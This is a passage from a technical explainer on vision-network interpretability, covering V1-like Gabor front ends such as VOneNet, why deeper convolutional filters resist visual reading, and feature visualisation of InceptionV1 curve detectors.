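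*Making neural networks more neural* (Freeman, 2026), a commentary on the study, reports that the Gabor network recognised sketches well after training on photographs, while conventional networks did poorly when the style changed. Other kinds of filter did not do as well in the first layer, so the Gabor shape mattered. Gabor filters that training could adjust also did worse than fixed ones, so the shape alone was not enough. Training on photographs apparently moved the adjustable filters towards values that suited photographs but worked less well on drawings.

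To find the reason, Kang and colleagues counted how many principal components were needed to account for most of the variance in the first layer's outputs. If four components have variances of 5, 3, 1 and 1, for example, the first two account for 80 per cent of the total. The Gabor layer needed about 6 components on average and the conventional layer about 9. They argue that a simpler representation gives the later layers fewer peculiarities of the training images to learn.

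That explanation is plausible but incomplete. A low component count cannot be an advantage in itself, because a layer with a single filter would need only one component and would recognise very little. A low count helps only if the missing dimensions carry information specific to one style. Reducing a conventional layer to six dimensions could test this.

The networks also differed in a much later layer, the first in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Kang and colleagues plotted this layer's responses with t-SNE, which places similar responses close together in a plane. The conventional network tended to group images by style, with photographs and sketches in separate clusters, whereas the Gabor network grouped dogs together. As Freeman points out, Kang and colleagues do not explain this difference, though the later layer could inherit it from the first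 layer.

An earlier preprint of the work, *Hard-wired visual filters for environment-agnostic object recognition*, attributes the advantage to the fixed filters leading the network to encode an object's overall form instead of its local texture. To test this, Kang and colleagues emphasised edges in the images with Frangi filters, which pick out line-like structures. They also cut images into pieces and shuffled them, which keeps much of the texture but breaks up the shape. Both networks lost accuracy on both kinds of image, but the Gabor network lost less than the conventional one on the edge images and more on the shuffled images.

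Freeman calls the shuffling a weak test of texture and suggests real textures such as bark, fur and cloth instead. Shuffled pieces still contain short stretches of outline, and the cuts add straight edges. The edge test has a weakness too. Gabor filters respond strongly to lines, so the Gabor network's first layer may explain why it did better on the edge images, whether or not its later layers relied on overall shape.

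Fixed filters also helped when the same group trained networks on one image style after another. A network that learns sketches after photographs often loses its ability to recognise photographs because the new training overwrites the old weights, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Kang, Baek and Paik (2024), in *Inherent Receptive Fields in the Early Layer Enable Continual Learning*, found that networks with fixed Gabor filters kept more of their earlier performance and represented the different styles more similarly. New training cannot overwrite a fixed layer, so other suitable fixed filters might provide some of the same benefit.

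### Shortcuts, distance and hidden parts

Evans and colleagues reached a similar result five years before the PACS study. Their networks with fixed banks of biological filters, especially Gabor filters, tolerated noise better and gained about 20 to 35 per cent in accuracy on new kinds of test image. They explain this in terms of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an incidental feature that identifies the class.

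In earlier experiments, the same group had deliberately added such features to the training images. In the extreme case, a single pixel was enough to identify the class. Ordinary networks learned to use the planted features and often learned little about shape. Networks with fixed Gabor filters relied on them much less, but their overall accuracy also fell.

The size of the filters may explain part of this. Suppose all 121 weights of an 11 by 11 filter have the same magnitude, a. A single pixel of brightness h changes the output by ha, while stripes of the same contrast that match the filter everywhere change it by 121ha. Unlike a broad, fixed Gabor filter, a learned filter can become sensitive to a single pixel by putting most of its weight on one spot.

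Smaller studies have found similar but more modest effects. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) trained networks on images taken at one camera distance and tested how well they generalised. Applying Gabor filters at several scales before the network improved accuracy slightly. With ResNet-18, average accuracy ranged from 88.2 to 94.4 per cent, depending on which of four versions of the filtering was used. The versions differed much more after training at 39.5 or 47 centimetres than after training at 54.5 or 62.

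*Bioinspired CNNs for border completion in occluded images* (2026) covered parts of its test images with stripes or grids. BorderNet, its network with biologically inspired filters, consistently beat LeNet-5 on handwritten digits, handwritten characters and small pictures of clothing. LeNet-5 is an old, small network and the images are simple, so the result is weak evidence that such filters would help a modern network with photographs.

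### VOneNet

The best-known attempt to copy V1 reproduces more than V1's filters. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first compared existing networks. They found that networks with a layer that better matched recordings from primate V1 also better resisted adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes made to an image so that the network mislabels it. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows all the weights and can calculate which change to each pixel will raise the error most.

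A correlation across networks does not show that resembling V1 makes a network robust, so Dapello and colleagues built the resemblance in. They replaced the first layer of several networks with a fixed "VOneBlock", which works in three steps:

1. A bank of Gabor filters processes the image. The program draws their orientations, spatial frequencies and sizes at random from the distributions that physiologists measured in V1.
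2. Half of the channels, 256 in the standard version, act as simple cells and rectify the filter outputs. The other 256 follow the usual model of a complex cell.
3. Random noise changes each output a little every time, as in real neurons.

A small trainable layer then compresses the 512 channels to the number the rest of the network takes as input, 64 for ResNet-18. The remaining layers train as usual.

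The noise is roughly Poisson, meaning its variance is about equal to the mean output. An output with a mean of 4 therefore has a standard deviation of about 2, half its mean. The VOneBlock scales its outputs to match the number of spikes a V1 neuron fires in 25 milliseconds, which is about 0.3 on average. At that mean, the standard deviation is about √0.3, or 0.55, nearly twice the mean.

VOneNets beat the original networks by 18 per cent, and the best competing defences by 3 per cent, on a combined test of white-box attacks and common image corruptions such as blur and noise. Dapello and colleagues found benefits in AlexNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a shallow network modelled on the visual cortex. They conclude that every part of the VOneBlock contributes and that different parts protect against different disturbances.

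### How much of the gain came from noise

A combined score can hide where an improvement comes from. The NeurIPS reviews of *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex* (2020) give a less flattering breakdown of the submitted results. One reviewer found that the model improved mainly against adversarial attacks, mostly because of the noise, and only marginally against ordinary damage. Another suspected that the noise helped against attacks and the Gabor filters helped against ordinary damage. One reviewer called the drop in accuracy on undamaged images substantial, while another called it minimal.

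Noise can make a network look safer than it is, because an attacker needs to know how each pixel affects the error, and the noise changes the measured effect on every run. Averaging over n runs reduces the random part of the measurement by a factor of √n, which is about 3.2 for ten runs and 10 for a hundred. Dapello and colleagues had averaged over ten, and the sceptical reviewer asked whether averaging over more would make the attack succeed more often.

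Dapello and colleagues had also tried adding noise to an ordinary ResNet-50, which helped less than the full VOneBlock. The reviewer pointed out that this comparison is fair only if the two networks' outputs are similar in size. If the ordinary network's outputs averaged 30 instead of 0.3, the same kind of noise would be ten times weaker relative to the signal. The reviewer accepted the paper after Dapello and colleagues added more controls, but remained somewhat sceptical and still saw no clear explanation of why the VOneBlock should work.

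A third objection was to the name. If the block's advantage comes from its likeness to V1, it should predict V1 responses better than an ordinary network does, and the reviewer found no such test in the submission. In the recordings described earlier, a bank of Gabor filters with simple and complex units predicted macaque V1 responses less well than VGG-19's fifth layer did, which gives some reason to doubt that the block would do better. The VOneBlock also lacks divisive normalisation.

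### Later tests of the VOneBlock

*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) challenged the idea that V1's details matter. It replaced the V1-like noise with simpler versions, including Gaussian noise of constant strength, and, in another test, removed the noise. It also replaced the Gabor bank with a scattering transform, whose wavelets are not based on recordings from monkeys. Scattering followed by plain Gaussian noise resisted attacks better than the VOneBlock.

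*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compared filters drawn from the measured V1 distributions with filters drawn evenly from the same range of properties, and the V1 version performed better on images with ordinary damage, such as blur. The two results can both be right, because V1's particular mix of filters may help with this kind of damage without being the best defence against the deliberate attacks considered in the first result.

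Other successors also model the stages of visual processing before V1. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) reports that this improves robustness. Its models for Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel photographs, had no noise in the VOneBlock, so random outputs cannot explain their results. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) extended this approach in their Early Vision Networks, which combine the VOneBlock with a model of subcortical vision.

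Even filters that copy V1 accurately can lose information through the stride. The Tiny ImageNet version treats 64 pixels as 2 degrees of the visual field, or 32 pixels per degree, and applies the filters at every second pixel. That gives 16 samples per degree, enough to represent waves of up to 8 cycles per degree, but the filters are tuned to frequencies as high as 11.3 cycles per degree. The finest simple-cell channels are therefore aliased, as in AlexNet's first layer. The complex-cell channels largely avoid this because their outputs do not rise and fall with every stripe.

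*Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) used the published weights of the AlexNet version of VOneNet because attempts to retrain it were not effective. This makes VOneNet's robustness results harder to check with a different training procedure, though it does not contradict them.

Copying V1 in the first layer does not make the later layers more like the brain either. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measured how sharply a network's response changes direction from one video frame to the next. If a bright dot moves across three pixels, the frames are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The steps between them are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), so the direction turns by 120 degrees. A representation that recorded only the dot's position, as 1, 2 and 3, would not turn at all, and would make the next frame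 easy to predict.

The path became more curved again after the V1 stage in a VOneNet with a CORnet back end, whereas it became steadily straighter through the layers of the other biologically inspired models tested. An ordinary network trained on adversarial images produced straighter paths than the biologically inspired models did, although animals don't learn to see that way.

### Would training find the same filters?

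Trainable Gabor layers seem to develop filters like those in AlexNet's first layer. In *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, the filters settled into similar blobs, edges and bars of various sizes. But the formula forced every filter to be a Gabor function, so training could adjust only parameters such as width and wavelength. The filters also had a single channel, so they could not develop AlexNet's colour contrasts.

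Kang and colleagues started with a set of Gabor filters that worked well across image styles when kept fixed. When they let training adjust the filters, the filters transferred less well. The training objective did not reward accuracy on sketches that the network had never seen. In their first comparison, Dapello and colleagues also found that ordinary networks differ in how well they match V1, even though all of them had trained on ImageNet. Training on labelled photographs reliably produces filters with stripes and edges, but it does not reliably produce the mixture of filters found in V1 or the mixture that works best on unfamiliar images.

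## Why can deeper filters not be read as images?

A first-layer filter can be read as an image because each weight multiplies a pixel and the unit's output depends on a single weighted sum. Filters in later layers can't be read this way because their weights multiply the outputs of earlier units, and rectifiers and pooling come between those outputs and the image.

### Weights that multiply channels

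AlexNet's second layer has 256 filters, each 5 by 5 by 48. Each filter takes input only from the 48 first-layer channels on its own graphics card and has one slice, a 5 by 5 grid of weights, for each channel. The layer therefore has 256 × 48 = 12,288 slices. The third layer's 384 filters take input from all 256 second-layer channels, so that layer has 384 × 256 = 98,304 slices.

A program can draw any slice as a small grey picture, but its bright and dark squares represent weights on an earlier channel's outputs rather than light and dark. For example, a slice might have −1, 0, +1 in its middle row and zeros elsewhere, and its channel might respond to fine vertical stripes. This pattern would measure a difference in brightness if applied to pixels, but here it measures whether there are more stripes on the right than on the left. Where a plain wall meets a striped curtain, the channel's values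 along that row could be 0, 0, 5, and the slice would contribute 5 to the sum even if the wall and curtain were equally bright on average. The oriented patterns that Hadji and Wildes fitted in later layers are also patterns in earlier units' outputs, and need not match any stripes in the photograph.

Combining the slices into one colour picture does not work either, because the filter has 48 channels and a screen has only red, green and blue. A program could reduce the channels to three, but the colours would then be arbitrary labels, and the picture would usually leave out much of the filter.

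The order of the slices is also arbitrary. Swapping two first-layer filters and then swapping the matching slices in the second layer leaves the network's output unchanged. The contrast of a slice can mislead too, because for any positive number c

max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z)

In a network without normalisation, you can multiply a first-layer filter and its bias by 10 and divide the matching second-layer slices by 10 without changing the output. The slices then look ten times fainter.

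With patience, a person could still interpret some second-layer slices, because each one applies to the output of a first-layer filter that can be read as an image. Third-layer slices are harder to interpret because they apply to second-layer channels, whose filters cannot be read that way.

### Why rectified layers do not merge into one filter

If networks had no rectifiers or pooling, a program could translate every deep filter back into pixels. Suppose that the first layer has filters wₖ and a second-layer unit applies the slice vₖ to channel k. Without rectifiers, the unit is equivalent to a single pixel filter u, apart from a constant:

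u(c) = Σₖ Σₐ vₖ(a) · wₖ(c − a)

where a and c are positions. For one channel in one dimension, the filter −1, 0, +1 followed by the slice 1, 2, 1 gives −1, −2, 0, 2, 1. This is a wider and softer edge filter. Any number of purely linear layers would collapse in the same way, and the result would be an ordinary colour picture.

A rectifier between the layers prevents this. Consider a unit that adds the outputs of two first-layer channels with opposite filters, w and −w:

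f(x) = max(0, w·x) + max(0, −w·x) = |w·x|

For the step edge in the first section, w·x was 18, so the unit gives 18 + 0 = 18. With light and dark swapped, w·x is −18 and the unit gives 0 + 18 = 18. It responds strongly to both edges and gives 0 for a blank wall. Yet adding the two filters gives w + (−w) = 0, a uniform grey picture, which is the same picture we would get for a unit that never responded to anything.

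No other single pixel filter would describe this unit, because a linear filter that gives 18 for a patch x must give −18 for the negative patch −x. Trained networks can form such units because their Gabor-like filters usually come in opposite pairs.

The unit does have a correct picture for each edge separately. It acts as the filter w when w·x is positive and as −w when w·x is negative. More generally, a network built from weighted sums and rectifiers is linear until some rectifier switches on or off, so each combination of active rectifiers has its own pixel filter. An AlexNet second-layer filter has 1,200 inputs, each of which can be on or off, which gives 2¹²⁰⁰ combinations, although many of them cannot occur. Averaging the pixel filters over many images does not solve the problem, because w and −w average to zero.

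The bias can also change what a deep unit detects without changing a picture of its weights. Suppose a unit computes max(0, p + q + b), where p is the output of a channel for vertical edges and q is the output of a channel for horizontal edges. Each channel outputs 6 when its edge is present and 0 otherwise. With b = 0, the unit outputs 6 for one edge and 12 for both, so it responds to either edge. With b = −10, it outputs 0 for one edge and 2 for both, so at this contrast it responds only when both are present, as at a corner.

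### Pooling and larger receptive fields

Pooling adds more templates to each unit, because a pooled unit responds to the same pattern at several positions.

Suppose that a unit takes the maximum output of the filter −1, +1 at four neighbouring positions in a row of five pixels:

```
−1   +1    0    0    0
 0   −1   +1    0    0
 0    0   −1   +1    0
 0    0    0   −1   +1
```

The average of these four templates is −0.25, 0, 0, 0, +0.25, which does not contain a sharp edge. The pooled unit gives 1 for the sharp step 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 but only 0.25 for the gradual ramp 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1. The averaged filter gives 0.25 for both, so it doesn't show that the unit responds more strongly to sharp edges.

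The number of templates multiplies when a later unit combines several pooled outputs. If each output is the maximum over a separate block of 3 by 3 positions, two outputs allow 9 × 9 = 81 combinations of positions, and five allow 9⁵ = 59,049. A unit that detects a curve made of five short edges could therefore respond equally to many slightly different curves, but a single image can show only one of them.

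Receptive fields also grow while the filters shrink. AlexNet's first-layer outputs are 4 pixels apart. Pooling combines 3 by 3 of them, so each pooled value depends on 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels in each direction. The network keeps every second pooled position, which puts these values 8 pixels apart. A second-layer filter spans five of them and therefore covers 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels. The same calculation gives the later layers:

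| AlexNet layer | Width of filter | Width of receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 51 |
| 3 | 3 | 99 |
| 4 | 3 | 131 |
| 5 | 3 | 163 |

A third-layer slice has nine weights for a region 99 pixels wide. Enlarging the slice to 99 pixels would produce nine large squares, with none of the detail the unit responds to. That detail is in the earlier layers' weights. The main difficulty is that very different pictures of that size can produce the same output. The size itself is less of a problem, because a 99-pixel picture is easy to display.

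### Polysemantic units and superposition

A unit that detects corners or curves has one meaning, even if no single picture conveys it. Other units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated patterns. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Such units also make the next layer harder to interpret, because a large positive weight on this unit's channel could help detect cats, cars or both.

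One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units. A feature here is any property of the image that the network uses. To see how this could work, suppose that four units represent six features, and each feature activates a different pair of units:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
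| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds to A, B and C, so it is polysemantic. The next layer can still detect A alone by computing

max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1)

where u₁ and u₂ are the outputs of units 1 and 2. The result is 1 for A and 0 for each of the other five features. But if A and F occur together, all four units are active and every feature appears to be present. The scheme works only if few features are active at once, which is also the assumption behind sparse coding. If it does work, it saves many units. A layer of 256 units has 32,640 different pairs.

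The obstacles from channels and rectifiers follow from the network's arithmetic and affect every deep unit, even one with a single clear meaning. Superposition, by contrast, is a claim about what training produces, and it could be true of only some networks. Adding pictures of a single unit would not overcome it. Two pictures, w and −w, fully describe the unit that computes |w·x|, but even a complete set of pictures for unit 1 in the table would not show that the network distinguishes A from B, because that information is in units 2 and 3. A researcher would have to interpret combinations of units instead, which is the purpose of sparse autoencoders.

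A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if one unit carries the sum of two features and another carries their difference, both units respond to both features, but the layer has no more features than units.

### Depthwise filters

One family of networks has deep filters with patterns that people can recognise. In an ordinary convolutional layer, each output channel i has a separate slice Kᵢⱼ for each input channel j:

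Yᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ ∗ Xⱼ

A depthwise-separable layer splits the work into two steps. The depthwise step applies one filter Kⱼ to each input channel. The pointwise step then mixes the filtered channels, using a single weight for each pair of channels:

Yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · (Kⱼ ∗ Xⱼ)

In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) compare the number of weights in ordinary and separable convolutional layers. With C input channels, C output channels and k by k filters, an ordinary layer has k²C² weights and a separable one has k²C + C². For 96 channels and 7 by 7 filters, the ordinary layer has 451,584 weights and 9,216 spatial patterns, while the separable layer has 13,920 weights and 96 spatial patterns.

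In *Neural Echos* (2024), Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues examined depthwise filters from six kinds of network trained on ImageNet, including MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt. They rescaled each filter's weights to run from 0 to 1, then sorted the filters into three groups with k-means, which groups items around their averages. One group's average had a bright centre and a darker surround, and another's had the reverse. The third group contained all the other filters, and its average had no clear pattern.

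Ordinary filters from VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet201 showed no such patterns. One group from ResNet-50 had a centre-surround average, but the individual filters in it had no recognisable pattern. Filter size does not fully explain the difference, since the 3 by 3 depthwise filters in MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet did form centre-surround groups. Depthwise filters trained on CIFAR-10 also had no discernible pattern, which Babaiee and colleagues attribute to the dataset's small images and few classes.

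Babaiee and colleagues chose three groups because they expected two centre-surround types and a remainder, so the analysis does not show that the filters naturally form three groups. The rescaling also hides the difference between a blob and a centre-surround pattern when the filter is small. In one dimension, the blob 0, 1, 0 and the centre-surround pattern −0.5, 1, −0.5 both become 0, 1, 0, even though on a uniform input of 2 the original blob gives 2 and the original centre-surround pattern gives 0. In a larger filter, a ring darker than the outer border would still be visible after rescaling.

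Babaiee and colleagues also tested whether the patterns were useful by starting training with centre-surround filters, half with positive centres and half with negative ones, instead of random filters.

| Network | Random start | Centre-surround start |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt tiny, 7 by 7 filters | 76.17% | 76.74% |
| HorNet tiny, 7 by 7 filters | 76.06% | 76.40% |
| ConvMixer-512, 9 by 9 filters | 64.00% | 66.34% |

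The figures are ImageNet accuracies. The gains were small except in ConvMixer, where using only positive centres reduced accuracy to 64.78 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the new starting weights made little or no difference.

*Unveiling the Unseen* by Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), a larger analysis from the same group, covered millions of depthwise filters from all layers of various networks. It used autoencoders to group the filters and again found a few main clusters, which resembled differences of Gaussians and their derivatives. More than 90 per cent of the filters in ConvNeXt models and more than 95 per cent in ConvNeXt V2 models fell into these clusters.

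### Eight filters for a whole network

In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) asked how few patterns a depthwise-separable network needs. They trained an autoencoder to compress each 7 by 7 filter into one number between 0 and 1, then turned 50 evenly spaced numbers back into filters. These 50 were the candidates. They replaced every filter y in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the closest version of a candidate f:

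y ≈ af + b

Because a can be negative, one candidate can represent both a bright spot and a dark one. Adding the constant b to every weight in effect gives the network an extra, uniform pattern.

They then dropped candidates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy changed little until about ten candidates were left. After a second search among variations of the best ten, they settled on eight.

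ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's accuracy fell from 83.0 to 76.7 per cent when these eight patterns replaced its 6,624 original filters without any retraining. The largest model, with 49,632 filters, fell from 86.3 to 82.8 per cent. Eight random patterns reduced both models to about 0.1 per cent, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes. The eight original patterns also worked in HorNet Small, which has a different design, and its accuracy fell from 83.5 to 78.1 per cent.

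Networks trained from the beginning with the eight patterns fixed did better. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7 per cent, compared with 82.5 for the ordinary version and 82.9 for one that also had extensive pretraining. This result shows that the eight patterns are sufficient, but other sets might be too. The comparison did not include networks trained with eight fixed random patterns, and Chowers and Weiss's experiments with frozen random first layers suggest that later weights can compensate for quite poor filters.

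Lindeberg and colleagues compared the eight patterns with formulas:

| Filters | Pattern | Closest formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A strong weight next to a weaker one of opposite sign, displaced up, down, left or right | Difference between neighbouring positions |
| 5 and 6 | A broad positive area beside a broad negative one, horizontally or vertically | First derivative of a Gaussian |
| 7 | A positive centre with a slightly negative surround | Sharpening, or a difference of Gaussians |
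| 8 | A soft blob | Gaussian blur |

The shapes were checked by measuring how far the absolute weights spread in each direction. In a Gaussian derivative, the variance is 2σ² across the edge and σ² along it, a ratio of 2. The measured ratios for filters 5 and 6 were about 2.1 and 2.0. Filters 1 to 4 matched a difference between neighbours less closely. They were centred 0.56 to 0.69 positions from the middle of the grid, whereas an exact difference is centred half a position away.

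Replacing the eight learned patterns with ideal ones from the formulas gave almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. The best replacements had the same spread as the learned filters. Replacements that minimised the differences between individual weights did worse, so the closest visual match did not perform best.

These patterns resemble V1's receptive fields less than AlexNet's first-layer filters do. None has several stripes, and all the oriented ones are horizontal or vertical. Filters 5 and 6 closely resemble SIFT's gradient measurements once SIFT's blurring is included, and filter 7 resembles the centre-surround fields of the retina. However, the eight patterns were chosen for their effect on accuracy and may leave out rarer shapes, so some of the original filters could have looked like Gabor functions.

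### What a readable slice leaves out

A centre-surround filter in a deep layer does the same arithmetic as one applied to pixels, but on different quantities. The filter −0.5, 1, −0.5 gives 4 for the values 0, 4, 0 and 0 for the values 4, 4, 4. It detects an isolated bright spot if its input channel measures brightness, or a small patch of fur surrounded by something else if the channel responds to fur. When *Neural Echos* compares these filters with retinal cells, the comparison therefore concerns the shape of the weights, since retinal cells respond to light and most of these filters do not receive pixels.

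The pointwise step then mixes the filtered channels. In the last stage of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, each output has 768 mixing weights, one per channel, and these have no spatial arrangement, so they cannot be drawn as an image. ConvNeXt also adds each block's output to its input, so a channel can carry contributions from many earlier blocks, and looking at the latest block is not enough to know what the channel represents.

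*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, by Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, provides direct evidence that a depthwise filter's shape does not determine its role. They divided ImageNet into man-made and natural things and trained a ConvNeXt Tiny on the man-made half. They then copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them and trained the other weights on the natural half. Accuracy was 86.9 per cent, the same as for a network that learned its own filters. Shuffling the copied filters randomly among the layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2 per cent, and repeating only the first three layers' filters throughout the network gave 86.9 per cent. A filter from a late layer could evidently work in an early one once the pointwise weights had adapted to it.

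Babaiee and colleagues conclude that deep filters remain general, contrary to the common view that later layers become specialised for particular classes. Their conclusion is well supported for the spatial patterns in depthwise filters, but the units can still be specialised because the pointwise weights determine which channels each unit combines.

A further experiment tried to test the pointwise weights separately. It froze either the depthwise filters or the pointwise weights, taken from an earlier training run on the same food photographs. The network reached 87.3 per cent with frozen depthwise filters but only 63.6 per cent with frozen pointwise weights. Babaiee and colleagues suggest that freezing the pointwise weights makes the remaining weights difficult to train. The lower score does not prove that pointwise weights are specialised, since the frozen weights came from the same task.

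Recurrent networks provide another test, because they apply the same filters repeatedly and feed each result into the next pass. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) used feature visualisation to construct images that strongly activate a chosen filter at different passes. The images contained edges and textures for early passes and more abstract patterns for later ones. The comparison relied on visual judgement, but the filters' weights were identical at every pass, so the change must have come from their inputs.

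## What do other methods show about deeper layers?

Researchers study deeper units by finding images that activate them, constructing such images, or interpreting their weights in terms of earlier units already understood. Each method can mislead when used alone, but together they give strong evidence about some units. The best-studied case is a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1.

### Photographs that activate a unit

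The simplest method is to pass many photographs through the network and display the ones that activate a chosen unit most strongly. Because the photographs are real, the responses are ones that occur in practice. But the photographs don't show which part of each image caused the response. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one InceptionV1 curve detector show clocks, and someone who saw only these could easily mistake it for a clock detector.

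Looking only at the photographs that produce a unit's highest outputs can also hide a second kind of response. If a unit outputs 10 for wheels and 6 for faces, and the dataset contains thousands of wheels, the top nine photographs will all show wheels. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, avoided this by dividing the range from zero to the highest output into ten equal intervals and sampling photographs from each.

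### Projecting activity back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to show which part of a photograph activated a unit. They pass the photograph through the network, set every other output in the unit's layer to zero, and work backwards one layer at a time. Each backward step undoes pooling, applies a rectifier and applies the layer's filters in reverse.

Pooling discards positions, so the program has to record where each maximum came from. For example, applying the filter −1, +1 to the row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, and pooling keeps the 1. To reverse these steps, the program puts the 1 back in the second position and multiplies it by the filter, which gives 0, −1, +1, 0. This is a sharp edge in the right place, whereas averaging the filter over all the pooled positions would blur it.

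Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine strongest responses of each of several randomly selected channels back to pixel space. In their network, the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and the third to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer channels responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and fifth-layer channels to whole objects in various poses. This supports the common account that layers progress from edges to objects, although Zeiler and Fergus judged the pictures by eye. For one fifth-layer channel, the nine photographs seemed to have little in common, but the projections all showed grass in the background.

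As a check, they slid a grey square across a photograph and measured the channel's activity at each position. Activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection. The same test showed that the most active channel need not have the most influence on the network's answer. In a photograph of a car, the most active fifth-layer channel responded to lettering, but the probability of the correct label depended more on the wheel.

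The recorded positions come from the photograph, so part of the projection's layout also comes from the photograph. Springenberg and colleagues found that the method did not produce sharp, recognisable pictures for the higher layers of their network, which had no max-pooling and therefore no positions to record.

### Constructing an image

Feature visualisation does not need a photograph. It usually starts with random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the unit's output a, and changes the image x a little in the direction that raises the output:

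x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where η is the step size. Repeating this step is gradient ascent. Training changes the weights to reduce an error, whereas this procedure keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

The gradient of a first-layer unit's output before rectification is the filter w for any image, so gradient ascent gradually makes the image look like the filter. For the deeper unit that computes |w·x|, the gradient is w if w·x is positive and −w if it is negative. The starting noise therefore decides which of the two edges appears, and a single run never shows both.

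In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) reduced this problem by constructing several images at once and rewarding differences between them. For one InceptionV1 unit, a single image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur texture was a better description. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur. However, the reward can also add details unrelated to the unit.

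Gradient ascent on its own usually produces noise and fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but do not occur in photographs. Nobody fully understands why, but strides and pooling contribute. Suppose a layer has filters three pixels wide, with every weight equal to 1 and a stride of 2. Every second pixel belongs to two filter positions, and the pixels between them belong to only one. If all the outputs count equally, the gradient is twice as large at every second pixel, so gradient ascent draws fine stripes unrelated to what the unit detects.

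Regularisation means adding constraints that suppress such patterns:

- A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels favours smooth images. The row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total difference of 5, while the edge 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has only 1. The penalty also discourages genuine fine stripes.
- Randomly shifting, rotating or resizing the image before each step favours patterns that still activate the unit after small changes.
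- A second network, trained on real images, can restrict the search to realistic ones. This gives the most natural pictures, but it becomes hard to tell which details come from the unit and which from the second network.

*Feature Visualization* also recommends adjusting the waves that make up an image instead of its individual pixels, after scaling the waves to equal energy and removing correlations between colours. This whitening, described earlier, changes which of many good solutions gradient ascent reaches, but not which images give the highest output.

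A published visualisation therefore depends on the researcher's assumptions about natural images as well as on the unit. It still gives a kind of causal evidence that photographs cannot, because the procedure added every pattern to raise the unit's output or satisfy a known constraint.

### From edges to curves in InceptionV1

The weights of a deep filter are hard to read because they multiply channels. But if a researcher knows what those channels respond to, each weight has a meaning again. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, use the word "circuit" for a group of units and the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, researchers have followed such connections from the first layer to curve detectors in the fifth (counting each of the network's branched blocks as one layer):

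1. The first layer contains Gabor-like filters, mostly in pairs with light and dark swapped.
2. The second layer has 1 by 1 filters, so a single weight connects each pair of channels. Some units have positive weights on several Gabor channels of similar orientation, including both members of an opposite pair. They respond to an edge whichever side is bright, much like V1 complex cells. Perpendicular lines inhibit the layer's edge detectors.
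3. The third layer has 3 by 3 filters that join short edge segments into lines and very small curves.
4. The fourth layer joins these into larger curves. Its curve detectors also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way.
5. The fifth layer contains ten curve detectors for different orientations. They respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels.

The last step is the easiest to see in the weights. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. If the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve, surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or near zero. The early detector excites the later one when it finds a short piece of curve at any point along this curve. If the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

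To see why the negative weights are useful, suppose in a simplified example that the later unit takes input from three points, with weights of +1 for the matching early detector and −1 for the opposite one. At each point, a matching curve produces 4 in the first channel and 1 in the second, for a total of 12 − 3 = 9. An opposite curve reverses these values, giving 3 − 12 = −9, which the rectifier turns into 0. Subtraction of this kind could explain why the fifth-layer detectors no longer respond to opposite curves.

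The grids also rotate with the preferred orientation, which would be an odd coincidence if the units did not detect curves. But the reading is incomplete. The connection consists of a 1 by 1 filter, a rectifier and a 5 by 5 filter, and the displayed weights leave out the rectifier. Olah and colleagues also do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

### Are they really curve detectors?

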